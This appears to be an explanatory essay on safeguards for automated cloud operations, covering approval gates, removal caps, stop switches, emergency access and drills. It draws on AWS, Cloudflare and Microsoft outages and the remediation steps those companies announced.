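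Gates and caps work well together. If software can remove up to ten servers on its own but needs approval to remove more, an engineer gets one request about a pattern instead of a thousand about single servers. That request is also easier to answer well, because it is itself a sign that something unusual is happening.

Some actions are urgent and can't be undone. When a main database fails, software may have to promote a replica that lacks the last few seconds of changes, and those changes may be lost for good. A bank and a photo-sharing site would reasonably make different decisions about whether to accept that loss. The owner should decide in advance, since an engineer woken by an alarm is unlikely to make a better decision in two minutes.

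Engineers also need a tested switch that stops the automation. AWS needed nearly eleven hours to safely stop its storage machines' searches in April 2011, but in October 2025 its engineers could simply turn off automatic failover. The switch should stop only one function, and it shouldn't depend on the failing system.

Turning off automation also stops its useful work. AWS's load balancers ran without automatic failover for four and a half hours, and if a zone had really failed in that time, engineers would have had to move the traffic themselves. In January 2023, a faulty command disrupted Microsoft's worldwide network, which paused the systems that remove unhealthy devices and steer data. ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* reports that most services had recovered by 09:00 UTC, but some paths lost more data than usual from 09:35 until 12:43, when engineers finished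 restarting those systems by hand. A stop switch should come with a list of what is off and who will turn it back on.

Engineers can use a switch only if they can log in. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage of its network could lock out the people trying to repair it. It had emergency routes around this, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. Under Code Orange, it created backup ways to get authorisation for 18 key services and made them available to more staff. Each additional emergency route gives up some security for faster repair, because an attacker might use it too.

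Cloudflare then ran some small exercises, followed on 7 April 2026 by a drill with more than 200 people. Facebook's smooth recovery in 2021, which its engineers had rehearsed, is better evidence that drills work. Drills take up many people's time and can cause outages themselves. They also mostly rehearse failures that somebody has thought of. To address a failure it hadn't anticipated, AWS is building tests that run the lease manager's recovery process.

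### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes that AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft have announced.

| Company | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it has fixed the race condition and added protection against wrong plans | Done by the time of its report |
| AWS | Limit on the capacity a load balancer can remove, limits based on queue length, tests of the lease manager's recovery | No date given |
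| Cloudflare | Gradual release of most configuration changes, safer responses to bad configuration, backup access | Completed in 2026 |
| Microsoft | New traffic distribution, and Teams failover kept within the affected region | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Better automated outage notices, after the first one took about 20 minutes | End of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Separate gateway pools for different services | First quarter of 2027 |

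The most drastic measure was AWS's decision to switch off its DNS automation. The fault had occurred in one region, but the same programs ran elsewhere and could have hit the same race condition there. AWS doesn't explain how it would keep hundreds of thousands of address records up to date without these programs. Updating the records by hand would be slow and would bring back the risk of typing errors.

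The Pragmatic Engineer reports that AWS also plans to use formal methods, including for systems like this one. These methods check a design mathematically, for example against every order in which its programs might act, and are well suited to finding a race that depends on one program being unusually slow. They can find only violations of the rules that engineers write down. The newsletter also reports that improvements AWS made after a major outage in 2023 helped contain the 2025 outage, which is some evidence that such improvements are worth making.

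Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives dates for its planned steps but states that readers should not interpret the document as a commitment, and 365Fanatic notes that some of the steps have no date yet. Microsoft also aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. A service with 30% spare capacity can lose 0.5% of its servers a minute for an hour before that capacity runs out. The gateway lost at least 0.67% a minute, so a one-hour response would not have been enough without the changes to the gateway itself.

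According to IBTimes UK, the memos that describe this goal also mention load shedding and a plan for AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the system's health. This is a reasonable use of agents, because engineers lost hours on diagnosis in November and the agents would have no power to act.

### Safeguards that fail

Most of these safeguards are themselves automated, so they can fail too. Facebook's tool for blocking dangerous commands failed in 2021, and the AWS Enactors' check for outdated plans failed in 2025. People Matters' *Over 80 pc of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that the safeguards between the parts of Microsoft's gateway failed in November 2026. Windows Central writes that Microsoft's planned changes are meant to eliminate cascading failures, but after the November failure, that seems too much to expect from better separation alone.

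Snapstone is itself an automated recovery system, because it measures the health of the network and reverses changes when the reading gets worse. If an unrelated fault causes the drop, Snapstone may reverse a good change, which during an outage could be the repair. A cap has a similar weakness when the program that enforces it miscounts the servers.

A safeguard is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose runaway removals cause an outage once every five years, and a cap prevents nine out of ten of these outages but causes one itself every ten years. The service then has 0.12 outages a year from these two causes instead of 0.2, a 40% reduction, which is much smaller than the cap's 90% success rate suggests. If the cap caused an outage every five years, the service would be worse off with it.

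Engineers can improve those odds by keeping safeguards simple and deliberately triggering them regularly, since a defect in a safeguard that rarely runs can stay hidden for years. It also helps if a safeguard uses different information from the program it restrains. The backup controller in Google's London building failed because it ran the same logic as the first controller.

Cloudflare's February 2026 outage happened during Code Orange. Cloudflare says the two 2025 outages both came from code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The empty label behind the February outage was a closely related fault. The company has since written its lessons into mandatory rules, and AI software reviews all its code against them. People must also review any change that the software flags as a possible violation, but violations it misses don't get this extra review.
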